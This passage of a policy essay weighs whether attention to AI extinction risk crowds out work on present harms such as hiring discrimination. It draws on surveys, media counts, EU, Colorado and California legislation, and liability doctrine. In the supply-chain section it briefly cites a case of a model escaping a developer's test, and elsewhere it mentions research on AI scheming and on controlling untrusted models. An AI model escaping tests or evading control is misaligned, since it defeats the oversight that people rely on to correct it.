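| Public worry | People who read about extinction become less worried about bias or job losses | Their worry about present harms holds steady or rises |
| News coverage | Stories about present harms lose space as stories about extinction gain it | Present harms keep their space |
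| Money and researchers | Funders cut work on present harms to pay for safety research, or researchers switch fields | Both fields grow, with different funders and people |
| Company conduct | A company uses future risk to escape a duty it has now | Regulators and courts enforce the duty anyway |

### What people worry about

Public worry is the only one of the four that anyone has tested by experiment. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies from 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

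In each study, one group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first study, they were asked about AI's "capability" of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in the second study they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact if the outcome occurred. In the third study, they asked all three questions.

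The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability of causing existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, ratings for present harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, a few could look true by chance, so they also reported results corrected for the number of tests.

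| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of present harms | First result | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 in the first study, significant | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 in the second study, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 in the second study, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

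The −0.42 is the only result that looks like distraction. People who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by under half a point out of ten. This drop did not appear in the third study, which deserves more weight because it was larger and each person rated every statement. In the earlier studies, each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. In every group of the third study, people also thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, present harms than existential ones.

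The experiments cannot show what years of such headlines would do, because people read five headlines once and answered immediately. People could also rate every risk as serious, whereas an editor with one front page, a foundation with a fixed budget and a legislative committee with limited time all have to leave something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see software as human, similarly notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that talk of long-term risk does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

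*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports another survey, which did make people choose. In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group that wants public pressure for rules on AI, including rules against catastrophe, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the one most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one least likely to.

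Jobs scored highest on average, with children also near the top. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six themes. This result is a little more credible because it must have been unwelcome to people who care about extinction. But the scores reflect only what people say would move them, and each theme was tested with only three wordings. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely saw job loss as a political issue and thought it was up to them to retrain.

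The test also did not measure whether reading about extinction makes a message about jobs less effective. It does suggest that if people could attend to only one danger, they would be unlikely to focus on extinction.

Search data from 2023 are consistent with the view that concern about future AI does not reduce concern about present harms. That spring, the pause letter was published, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and the heads of the leading laboratories signed a statement on extinction risk. Afterwards, Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were 0.5 and 1.0 standard deviations higher than in the months before. But interest in AI was growing generally, and a regression meant to account for this finds that interest in extinction had effects close to zero on most topics. Greater interest in extinction was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright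 and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software. This evidence is weak because the method assumes that no outside event affected both sets of searches, which is hard to believe in a year with so much AI news.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low up to September 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about suicides linked to chatbots. So the one visible surge of public interest in regulating AI came with news of a present harm. The claim that concern about future AI distracts from present harms looks wrong for the general public, at least over months rather than decades.

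### What the news covers

Distraction is more plausible in journalism because space is limited. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes the work of independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that reporters emphasize possible extinction, which diverts attention from discrimination, inequality and environmental damage.

The best count suggests that extinction takes up a small part of the news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, which includes the whole burst of attention in 2023. They used a language model to find 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort each article into one or more categories of effect.

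About half the articles (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and a third (32.9%) covered legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%, compared with 13.0% for discrimination and bias alone. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%), but it was far less common than the leading categories in every region.

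The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the selected articles, often because of paywalls, and the model clearly misclassified roughly 15% of a hand-checked sample. Neither problem seems large enough to account for the gap between 7% and 51%. A bigger limitation is that these figures are totals for the whole period. A direct test of distraction would track coverage month by month to see whether stories about bias became rarer when stories about extinction became common.

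Other studies have similar findings. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that newspapers give more prominence than research papers to tangible harms, including misinformation and malicious use. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) finds that three leading American dailies emphasise everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures.

The Reuters Institute also cites research finding that industry largely leads AI coverage. If that is right, a reporter with a story about screening software is more likely to lose space to a product launch than to a piece about extinction. News coverage gives the distraction claim little support, although a few dramatic front pages could influence politicians in ways that would not show up in article counts.

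### Research money and researchers

Roytburg and Miller, who mapped the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, describe the fear that future AI will draw resources away from present harms as a fear of "deferred justice", in which society puts off fairness until it has dealt with speculative risks. This is plausible because a grant spent on one problem can't also be spent on another.

Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also cite grants from OpenAI and the Alignment Project, a British-led programme. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) gives these two as examples of funding aimed mainly at technical safety, and urges funders to allow for the higher cost of research with human participants.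 This matters for present harms because finding out how a hiring tool affects applicants usually requires studying applicants.

These figures show that safety research has rich backers, but not that the money would otherwise have funded work on present harms. A donor who funds alignment research for fear of extinction might, without that fear, have given to pandemic preparedness.

Early grant records don't show that concern about future AI reduced funding for work on AI's present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. DAIR's grant from the same foundation rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without specifying the period.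 But foundations plan far ahead, so decisions made in 2023 may be a poor guide to later ones. Settling the question would require yearly funding totals for work on present harms and on future AI from before 2023 to now, which Loi and colleagues do not provide.

Data on what researchers work on are better. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers, and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed at about 5% to 7%. If safety had grown by drawing researchers away from ethics, the ethics share should have fallen. Most of safety's gain in share must have come from other machine-learning research.

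Ethics research might have grown faster if safety research had not attracted new students, and counting papers cannot rule that out. Silva and Oduro worry more that safety research will set the standard for how everybody evaluates AI. Only 11% of the safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Some of this follows from the definitions, because the classifiers normally counted bias in language models as ethics. But the study also found papers showing that filters meant to remove toxic language can harm speakers of African American English. Those papers presented the harm as an ethics problem, even though the filters are safety measures.

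Nobody has shown that work on AI safety took money or people from work on AI ethics. Silva and Oduro's worry is more plausible. If "safe" comes to mean only "unlikely to cause a catastrophe", a product could pass every safety test and still be unfair to the accountant.

### Companies that talk about the future

Loi and colleagues argue that long-term risk is a convenient subject for AI companies. If AI stays under control, the companies' profits are safe, and if it does not, profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, talking about long-term risk makes the companies look responsible and helps them avoid awkward questions about the products they sell now.

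This argument was more convincing before governments began to act on future risks. A company that expected talk of future danger to have no consequences for it would have been wrong, because SB 53 carries penalties and the eight states suing OpenAI want a court to restrict its future models.

The companies' own safety frameworks are better evidence for the charge. Silva and Oduro note that these documents mostly commit developers to act when a model could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or could escape human control. Most have no equivalent trigger for discrimination. The exceptions are Cohere's framework and Nvidia's, under which Nvidia refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee. A company must still follow discrimination law if its voluntary framework leaves discrimination out, but the omission would do damage if regulators began to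 treat the framework as a full list of the company's duties.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the premises of the common criticism that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then worsen present harms. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. It also finds that companies' recent public statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could hurt their brands, and that agreements at OpenAI seem to have discouraged discussion of all kinds of harm. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, especially if they discuss only future systems and play down the damage from existing ones.

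None of these critics produces a lobbying record or internal memo in which a company raised future risk to defeat a rule about present harm, which would be good evidence of deliberate distraction. Loi and colleagues report that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed someone in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI. That shows access to a lawmaker, but not that he neglected present harms as a result.

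Pointing to future AI risks to deflect attention from present harms would be nearly useless in a lawsuit. A developer sued because its model allegedly gave deadly medical advice gains nothing by telling the judge that a later model might be worse. Companies have more room to use this tactic where their duties are voluntary or their regulator is understaffed. It is reasonable to suspect that some do, but the evidence so far does not show how often they use it or whether it works.

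### Can the two concerns help each other?

Law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that arguing over whether future risks distract from present harms does more damage than the distraction itself, because politicians are unlikely to act while the people calling for regulation disagree about why AI is dangerous. They expect each concern to strengthen the other. Lawmakers can amend rules written for present harms when new threats appear, which is easier than starting from nothing. Fear of catastrophe can also win support for regulation from people who had never thought much about privacy or discrimination.

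They also argue that the same precautions often address both present harms and future risks. Testers who attack a model to see whether it produces abusive content also learn how easily someone can manipulate it and what dangerous information it holds. Liability for ordinary accidents can get developers into the habit of testing carefully before anything worse happens.

The point about shared tools is partly right. The same auditor might examine both hiring software and frontier models, but someone still has to tell the auditor to look for age bias, and SB 53 does not require this.

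Large organisations routinely plan for very different dangers. The directors of a chemicals company can discuss the risk of a spill next month and the eventual end of their carbon-intensive business in the same meeting, and give each the effort that its likelihood and severity warrant. People who think extinction gets too much attention could similarly argue that others have overestimated its probability. This will not satisfy critics who regard assigning a probability to extinction as itself a political move, and Loi and colleagues come close to that view.

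Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and a well-known critic of AI hype, has said publicly that he was wrong to think concern about future AI would distract from present harms. He thinks it has not had that effect on individual opinion or on the coalitions that lobby for laws. He also thinks the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they have generally been unwilling to work together.

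Some people make the opposite complaint, that attention to present harms crowds out preparation for severe ones. *Big bang, low bar* is a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The general case for preparing is the same as for insurance. A large enough loss is worth guarding against even if it is unlikely, and by the time everyone accepts that the danger is real, it may be too late.

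Trippenbach and colleagues describe one way such crowding out could happen. They hope that anger about children and chatbots will lead to mandatory testing, independent audits and liability, which would also help protect against catastrophe. But they admit that this anger might lead only to parental controls and warning labels, which could calm the public without enabling any regulator to examine a dangerous model.

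Research on severe risks looks thin. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted, only 28 were mainly about scheming by AI systems, keeping untrusted models under control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Such work often appears in reports from companies and non-profits, which a count of conference papers misses. Ethics researchers can hardly be blamed for the rest of the shortfall, since safety researchers chose their own topics, and 72% of the safety papers were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave.

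## Have the two kinds of law displaced each other?

A research field can grow by attracting new people and money, but a legislature has limited time to pass bills. So if concern about future AI is pushing aside work on present harms, the effect should be easier to find in lawmaking than in research.

One kind of law displaces the other when it causes the other to weaken. Suppose a state senator is sponsoring two bills, one on hiring software and one on frontier models. The hiring bill might die because its committee spent the last week of the session on the frontier bill. It might fall short of votes because some members felt that one AI law was enough for the year. Or the senator might abandon it in return for the industry dropping its opposition to the frontier bill. The hiring bill could equally displace the frontier bill.

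If a hiring bill fails in the year a frontier bill passes, the timing is weak evidence that one displaced the other, because employers may have lobbied harder than AI laboratories did. The frontier bill displaced the hiring bill only if lawmakers would have treated the hiring bill differently if nobody had proposed the frontier bill.

### Europe delayed only part of its AI Act

Europe's record looks most like displacement. The AI Act contains both use-based rules and rules for general-purpose models. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main use-based duties less than a month before many of them were due to begin. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. The dates in this table come from a summary by the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

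| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
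| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent | None | December 2, 2026 |

For some products the delay could last much longer than 16 months. A private company's high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore release a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and keep selling it under the old rules for years, as long as it made no significant design changes. Few software companies would want to go that long without such changes, but the later start date gives more of them the option.

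The Omnibus changed little for general-purpose models. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with their duties. The Commission, the EU's executive, can no longer approve that code through a formal legal act, but it must still publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. On August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*, 2026).

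The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. If a frontier developer sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool. It could inspect the company's premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income. So although the Omnibus delayed the hiring rules, it also gave a stronger regulator the job of enforcing some of them.

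### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) blames the late arrival of the official technical standards that tell companies how to comply with the act's rules for high-risk systems. Without those standards, the vendor of a screening tool would have had to work out for itself what level of accuracy the law expects. The preamble also blames delays in setting up many of the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules.

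This was less of a problem for general-purpose models. The Commission supervises them itself, so no national authority had to be ready, and developers already had their code of practice. In September 2025, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness shaped EU policy, said that the codes of practice had "clarified responsibilities" but that the EU should pause the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks (Euronews, 2025).

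*Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the heads of more than 40 companies, including Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, wrote to the Commission in July 2025 to ask for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. In November the Commission nevertheless proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

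Lobbying probably contributed to that reversal. Pala (2026) reports that lawmakers hurried the measure through because industry and member states doubted that companies and regulators would be ready. But lobbying cannot easily explain why the companies got only half of what they wanted. The missing standards and the timing explain this better. By November 2025 the duties for general-purpose models had been in force for three months, and suspending a rule that companies are already following is harder than postponing one that has not taken effect.

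Politicians also talked about competitiveness. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the member states, called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The law was one of ten simplification packages the Commission had proposed since February 2025, on subjects including farming, chemicals and sustainability. A campaign that broad would probably have covered hiring software even if the EU had never regulated frontier models.

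Some critics of the delay did not want the original duties back. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the high-risk rules demand too much of companies, and that the Omnibus gave Brussels more time without fixing them. On this view, the rules ran into trouble because of their design, which again is unrelated to frontier AI.

Work on general-purpose models could still have contributed slightly to the delay by taking up officials' time. Besides the late standards, the preamble mentions late guidance and "common specifications", both of which the Commission has to write. From September 2024, experts appointed by the Commission were drafting the code for general-purpose models, and officials who worked with them had less time for guidance on hiring software. However, nobody involved has publicly given this as a reason, and it would not explain why standards bodies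 and national governments were also late.

The negotiations show some sign of a bargain, but frontier rules don't seem to have been part of it. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the European Parliament's work on the law, said he was pleased that "alongside simplification measures" the deal banned apps that undress people in photographs. He called the ban a key part of Parliament's mandate, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. If Parliament accepted the delay in return for something, the most likely candidate is this ban, which is a rule about present harm. The final text passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

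### Colorado's retreat

Colorado cut back its law more than Europe did. The legislature repealed the state's 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. The replacement, the act on notices and explanations, drops the 2024 act's duty of care, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general.

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act with doubts. In a letter to lawmakers, quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024), he worried about its effect on a growing industry and about a patchwork of state rules. He asked the legislature to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Lawmakers could not agree on a revision in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session later that year they only moved the start date to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

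Polis then set up a working group in October 2025. The group published a proposal in mid-March 2026, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026). Lawmakers introduced the bill on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14.

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 cannot have started the effort to change Colorado's AI act, although a law firm's analysis on Mondaq suggests that federal pressure was perhaps the main cause. The order told federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, and it named Colorado's act as an example. By then, Polis had wanted changes for 18 months, the legislature had tried twice to make them, and the working group had been meeting since the autumn. The order may have strengthened the position of members who wanted a lighter law, since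 the group went on negotiating for three months afterwards.

Near the end, the AI company xAI added pressure by suing in federal court to block the 2024 act, and the Justice Department joined the case on its side. The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent *disparate impact*, which is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effect on a protected group, without proof of intent.

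Colorado's attorney general agreed temporarily not to enforce the act, and a judge formalized the agreement in an order on April 27. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the order also covered any replacement passed in the same session, until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The suit probably made lawmakers hurry, but it does not explain the substance of the new act, because the working group had published its proposal before xAI sued.

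Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) describes the replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI act as an attempt to appease technology companies. School districts had also complained that the 2024 act was too burdensome. On the day Governor Polis signed the replacement, he also signed a law requiring state agencies to review all their regulations every five years. He said he wanted "the minimum amount of regulation to achieve the best outcome", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both AI acts, called the first one "pretty aggressive" and thought he had been a little ahead of his time.

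Some of the people the old act was meant to protect accepted the new one. The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026) reports that the working group included the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability coalition and large technology firms, and that the participants stood beside Polis at the signing. The two chambers passed the bill by a combined 91 votes to 7.

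At an earlier hearing, lawmakers had heard from Michelle Daily, a lawyer and veterinarian who started applying for scientific-writing jobs at 60 and got no interviews. A career coach told her that AI programs were rejecting her. She said the new bill was "not ideal" but that its right to human review would have made a difference in her case. Consumer groups may have reasoned the same way, because the alternative to the weaker new law was an old one that the state had promised a court it would not enforce.

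Frontier rules don't appear in this history. The legislature's overview of its technology bills (Vivek, 2026, in *Summary of Legislation 2026*) lists none on frontier models. The AI bills that passed dealt with hiring and other decisions about individuals, children's use of chatbots, health insurers' use of AI to review treatment, and AI in psychotherapy. Governor Polis vetoed another, which would have stopped companies from using surveillance data to set individual prices and wages. All of these bills concern systems in use now. Colorado's discrimination law lost most of its force without any frontier bill to compete with, which suggests that business opposition and a reluctant governor can be enough to weaken such a law.

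### California passed both kinds

In its 2026 session, California's legislature passed the two audit laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which can apply to both frontier models and hiring software. It also passed three laws aimed at present harms: SB 947 on dismissal by automated systems, SB 1119 on children's chatbots and AB 2 on injuries from social media. The legislature evidently had enough time and votes for both kinds of law.

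One good year could be misleading, but neither kind of law consistently prevailed in the years before it. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that would have gone further than the current law, SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. That October he vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted how employers use software to discipline and dismiss workers.

If signing SB 53, the frontier law, in autumn 2025 made Newsom or the legislature less willing to protect workers from software, the effect did not last long. A year later, a law on automated dismissal passed in the same session as the audit laws. Newsom had vetoed SB 7, the bill for workers, in the same autumn that he signed SB 53, but his stated objection was that it required notices from too many businesses, including those using harmless tools.

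California came closest to an explicit trade between the two kinds of law in the early draft of SB 813, which offered developers a presumption of reasonable care if they accepted outside checks on their models. This would have strengthened frontier governance partly by weakening the legal position of injured people. The legislature removed the presumption but kept the audits, which suggests that the law could pass without the trade.

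California did not have to choose between a hiring bill and a frontier bill, but a smaller state might. California has a full-time legislature, while Colorado's meets for about four months a year, so a shortage of time would be a bigger problem in Colorado. Many of the leading AI companies also have their headquarters in California, which gives its lawmakers unusual expertise but exposes them to unusually heavy lobbying.

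The records from Colorado, California and Europe are enough to reject the strong version of the distraction claim, which says that frontier rules regularly advance at the expense of rules about present harm. Colorado weakened its law even though no frontier law was competing with it, and California advanced both kinds of law together. The pattern in Europe fits the claim, but the reasons lawmakers gave don't support it.

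A weaker version of the claim could still be true. California might have passed a tougher dismissal law if its legislators had not also been working on audit bills, but there is no way to test this. Politicians' stated reasons are also imperfect evidence, since one who had traded away protection for job applicants would be unlikely to say so. And the three cases are not fully independent, because some of the same companies lobby in all of them.

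### How Congress could trade one for the other

The clearest way to trade one kind of law for the other is through *federal preemption*, in which a national law overrides state laws. The US Constitution makes a valid federal law supreme over any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also specify in a statute which state laws to override. It might set a minimum standard and let states go further, or forbid them to regulate the subject at all.

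Suppose Congress passed a law that required frontier developers to let government experts test their models and barred states from regulating AI. Frontier developers would then have a national regulator, but the accountant in Denver would lose her rights to notice, an explanation and human review, because those rights come from a Colorado law about AI.

The effect depends on how Congress words the ban. If it barred only state laws about catastrophic risk, it would override California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act but leave the accountant's rights intact. If it barred all state AI laws but exempted laws that apply to everyone, she could still sue for age discrimination. But she might never learn enough to sue, because the employer would no longer have to tell her that software had scored her or who made it.

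This sort of deal could attract both sides of a negotiation. AI companies would rather follow one national rule than fifty different ones, and people worried about catastrophe want a national regulator with real powers. Both could get what they want by giving up state consumer protections. Supporters of frontier rules would then be trading away protections that mostly benefit other people, such as job applicants and tenants.

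The main federal attempts at preemption have so far offered no such exchange. When Polis signed Colorado's first act in 2024, he also asked for a federal approach to "limit and preempt" the burdens that different states were creating, as R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* notes. A year later, he supported a House committee's proposed moratorium on state regulation of AI, according to Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*. The proposal would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years, without creating any federal rules for frontier models. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from the budget bill.

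The administration tried to get a similar result without Congress through the executive order of December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so the administration relied on federal agencies to challenge state laws and penalise the states that passed them. In a policy framework in March 2026, it asked states to align their AI laws with federal policy and warned that those that did not might face preemption. According to Mondaq, both documents favour light regulation in general, and neither offers strict frontier duties in return for weaker state laws.

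A general federal ban on state AI laws would cancel California's requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports, as well as Colorado's requirement that rejected applicants receive an explanation. People concerned about present harms and people concerned about future ones therefore have the same reason to oppose it.

The three leading frontier bills before Congress in early December 2026 do not include the trade either, because all would leave stronger state laws in place. That could change during negotiations. Frontier rules need votes from members who dislike regulation, and a ban on state AI laws is an obvious request for them to make in return.

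## Which company in the supply chain is responsible

The accountant's lawyer has to decide which of the model developer, the vendor and the forty employers to sue for discrimination. The hospital's patients have an easier choice because a single company built the model and ran the test it escaped from.

### What each company controls and knows

This is roughly how control and knowledge divide in the accountant's case.

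| Party | Controls | Knows | Often does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and its terms of use | How the model performs on general tests | That anyone uses it to rank accountants |
| Vendor | The instructions to the model and the way its reply becomes a score | How the product works | Applicants' ages, and who got the job |
| Employer | Whether to use the tool, the cut-off score and who reviews the results | Whom it interviewed and hired | Why a CV scored 31 out of 100 |
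| Applicant | Her CV | That she was rejected | Nearly everything else |

The companies in the chain could fail to notice that the tool marks down older people even if none of them lies or hides anything. Someone would have to compare ages with scores for a large number of applicants. The vendor has the scores from all forty employers but may have no ages. Each employer could estimate ages from graduation dates, but only for its own applicants, who may be too few to reveal a pattern.

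### How blame gets lost

When many people contribute to an accident, each can point to someone else whose contribution looks worse. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), borrowing the phrase from political theory. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The causes included programming errors, poor testing, the lack of safety locks that earlier models had, and error messages that operators had learned to ignore. To strengthen accountability, Nissenbaum wanted clearer standards of care for software and *strict liability* for producers of consumer software, which would make them liable for harm even if they had not been careless.

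*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the actions of machines that learn from experience. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does, but a machine that learns can end up following rules that no human wrote and that its maker could not have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either accept this gap in responsibility or give up such machines.

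The usual reply is that people still chose to build the machine and use it for a particular job. A dog's owner cannot predict when it will bite, but can decide whether to let it loose in a playground. The vendor in the accountant's case may be unable to explain her score of 31, but it decided to ask a language model for a single number, leave her graduation date in the CV, and sell the result without comparing scores by age. Matthias's argument has some force against blaming an individual programmer for one strange output, but it is much weaker against making a company pay, because courts can require compensation without finding anyone morally to blame.

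Sometimes a person who had little control is blamed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", because they shield the company or the technology from blame as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash. In *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, Montgomery (2026) applies the idea to recruiters, who see the software's recommendation but not the reasoning behind it. Research on automation has found that people, including experts, examine a machine's output less critically than their own judgement. A recruiter with 300 scored CVs to clear in a morning will approve most of the scores, and the employer's records will list all 300 as human decisions.

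Colorado's right to human review calls for care, because if an employer gives even a well-trained reviewer only four minutes per case, the reviewer mostly serves as someone to blame.

### Legal routes up the chain

The law has several ways to reach a company that never dealt with the injured person.

An *agent* is a person or company that acts on another's behalf. If an employer hands part of its hiring to an outside company, a court may treat that company as the employer's agent and apply discrimination law to it directly. The employer remains liable too, because it cannot escape its duties by delegating them. The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* uses this agency argument.

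The *component-maker doctrine* comes from product liability. Under the American Law Institute's widely used summary of the law, the maker of a component is liable for harm caused by a defect in the component itself. It is also liable if it played a substantial role in building the component into the finished product and doing so made the product defective, causing the harm. A company that sells ordinary bolts does not have to pay when somebody builds a bad ladder with them, but it might if its engineers helped design the ladder. The claimant in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* used this theory against Google.

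Suppose a company builds a drug-dose calculator on top of a general-purpose model. If the model makes arithmetic errors that cause an overdose, the patient can argue that the model was a defective component. If the model works well but the app confuses milligrams with micrograms, the model developer has a good defence, unless its staff helped to design the app. Many developers send engineers to help large customers, which could make the developers liable.

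A model developer may also argue that someone else changed its product. Manufacturers can usually avoid liability if another company made a *substantial modification* after the sale and the change caused the injury. Many courts reject this defence if the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. A vendor that trains a model further on an employer's past hiring decisions has arguably made a substantial modification, and if those decisions favoured younger applicants, the vendor is mainly responsible for the resulting bias. But a developer that sells a service for customising its models would struggle to argue that customisation was unforeseeable. Europe's new product liability law also treats a company that substantially modifies a product as a manufacturer.

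Product liability mostly covers physical injury and property damage, so the two product doctrines would help the patient but probably not the accountant, whose loss is a job. She has to rely on discrimination law, and therefore on the agency argument.

A court can find several companies at fault for the same harm and divide the damages among them. How much the victim receives then depends on which rule the state uses and on whether all the companies can pay.

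### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with a finance degree, who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and been rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. He was also rejected for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

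Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not allege enough facts to bring Workday within the discrimination statutes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. He then filed a more detailed complaint. Most of the case's importance comes from Judge Rita Lin's July 2024 ruling on that complaint, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

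Mobley's lawyers first argued that Workday was an employment agency. Lin rejected this because employment agencies find candidates for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She accepted their other argument, that Workday was the employers' agent. The federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and appeals courts elsewhere had held agents liable when employers delegated a traditional function such as hiring to them. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday the task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others.

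Workday replied that it only sells software. Lin tested this argument with a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool rejects every graduate of historically Black colleges but hides this from the employers using it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an intentional discrimination claim against those employers would fail unless they knew. It seemed that nobody would then be liable for deliberate racism unless the vendor could be sued as an agent.

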